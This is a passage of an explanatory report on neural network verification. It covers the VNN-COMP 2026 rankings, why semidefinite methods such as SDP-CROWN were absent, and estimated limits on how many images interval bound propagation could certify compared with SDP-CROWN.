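The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) offers a more independent comparison, because the organisers run all the tools themselves on hardware of equal cost. The 2026 competition had 13 entrants (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The main track contained 3,373 problems in 24 benchmarks, from aircraft collision avoidance to image classification. A tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for each wrong answer. The organisers then scaled the scores so that every benchmark had equal weight.

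α,β-CROWN won with bound propagation, branch-and-bound and cutting planes, plus mixed-integer programming on small networks. Vibecheck came second with a similar mixture of methods, which its developers wrote over two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. PyRAT, in third place, propagates zonotopes, sets that record how neurons depend on shared sources of variation, and also branches. NeuralSAT came fourth by combining linear bounds with techniques from logic solvers.

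Semidefinite programming appears in none of the 13 tool descriptions. The winning team does not list SDP-CROWN among its verifier's components, although its faculty adviser, Huan Zhang, co-authored both SDP-CROWN papers.

The competition would have been a poor test of SDP-CROWN's main advantage, which is on inputs that range over a Euclidean ball. Every benchmark in the main track has a version in an older specification language that could not express general linear constraints or Euclidean balls. The problems therefore mostly use boxes, which suit interval-based bounding lines.

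Full semidefinite programs would also have been too slow for many of the competition's problems, so the absence of semidefinite tools is better evidence of slowness than of loose bounds. The time limits in the main track average 141 seconds per problem, about a quarter of the time the fastest semidefinite program in Boyer and colleagues' tests needed per image on the smaller MNIST network. Their combined program took over half an hour per image on CIFAR-100, but the competition's CIFAR-100 benchmark allowed about 100 seconds per problem on networks with millions of weights.

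SuperSimple, an intentionally basic tool, shows how well linear bounds perform without branching. It runs a PGD attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops if all three fail. It ranked ninth. Branching and cuts account for much of the best tools' lead, but tools also earn points by supporting more kinds of networks and searching better for counterexamples, so the ranking does not isolate the effect of tighter bounds.

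### Where interval arithmetic would rank

The two SDP-CROWN tables and Boyer and colleagues' comparison do not include interval bound propagation (IBP). For three networks in the 2025 test, however, the linear-programming results set an upper limit on how many images IBP could certify. The triangle relaxation of a ReLU lies inside the rectangle that interval arithmetic uses, and the linear program also had tighter limits on hidden neurons. Its bound is never looser than IBP's, so IBP cannot certify an image that the linear program fails to certify.

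| Network | Most that IBP could certify | SDP-CROWN | Smallest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, MLP | 9% | 32.5% | 23.5 points |
| MNIST, ConvSmall | 10% | 81.5% | 71.5 points |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-C | 24.5% | 42.5% | 18 points |

On the MLP, the full semidefinite program gains at least 44 points over IBP. For the other networks, α-CROWN's results give a rough upper limit on what IBP could certify, since α-CROWN with the best slopes is also at least as tight as IBP. The limit is only rough because a search that stops after 300 steps may miss the best slopes. α-CROWN certified no more than 5% on any of the five networks without Lipschitz training, so IBP would probably have certified almost nothing there.

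One entrant in the competition, Agate, relied on interval bound propagation (IBP), combined with an attack and repeated splitting of the input set. It came last, but its developer reports that a late bug made it submit invalid counterexamples, and it couldn't read some of the specifications. Its rank is therefore weak evidence about interval bounds.

These estimates apply to networks trained without interval bounds. The ranking can be quite different on networks trained with IBP. In Jovanović and colleagues' MNIST experiment, for example, IBP verified more images than CROWN when each method was used for both training and verification.
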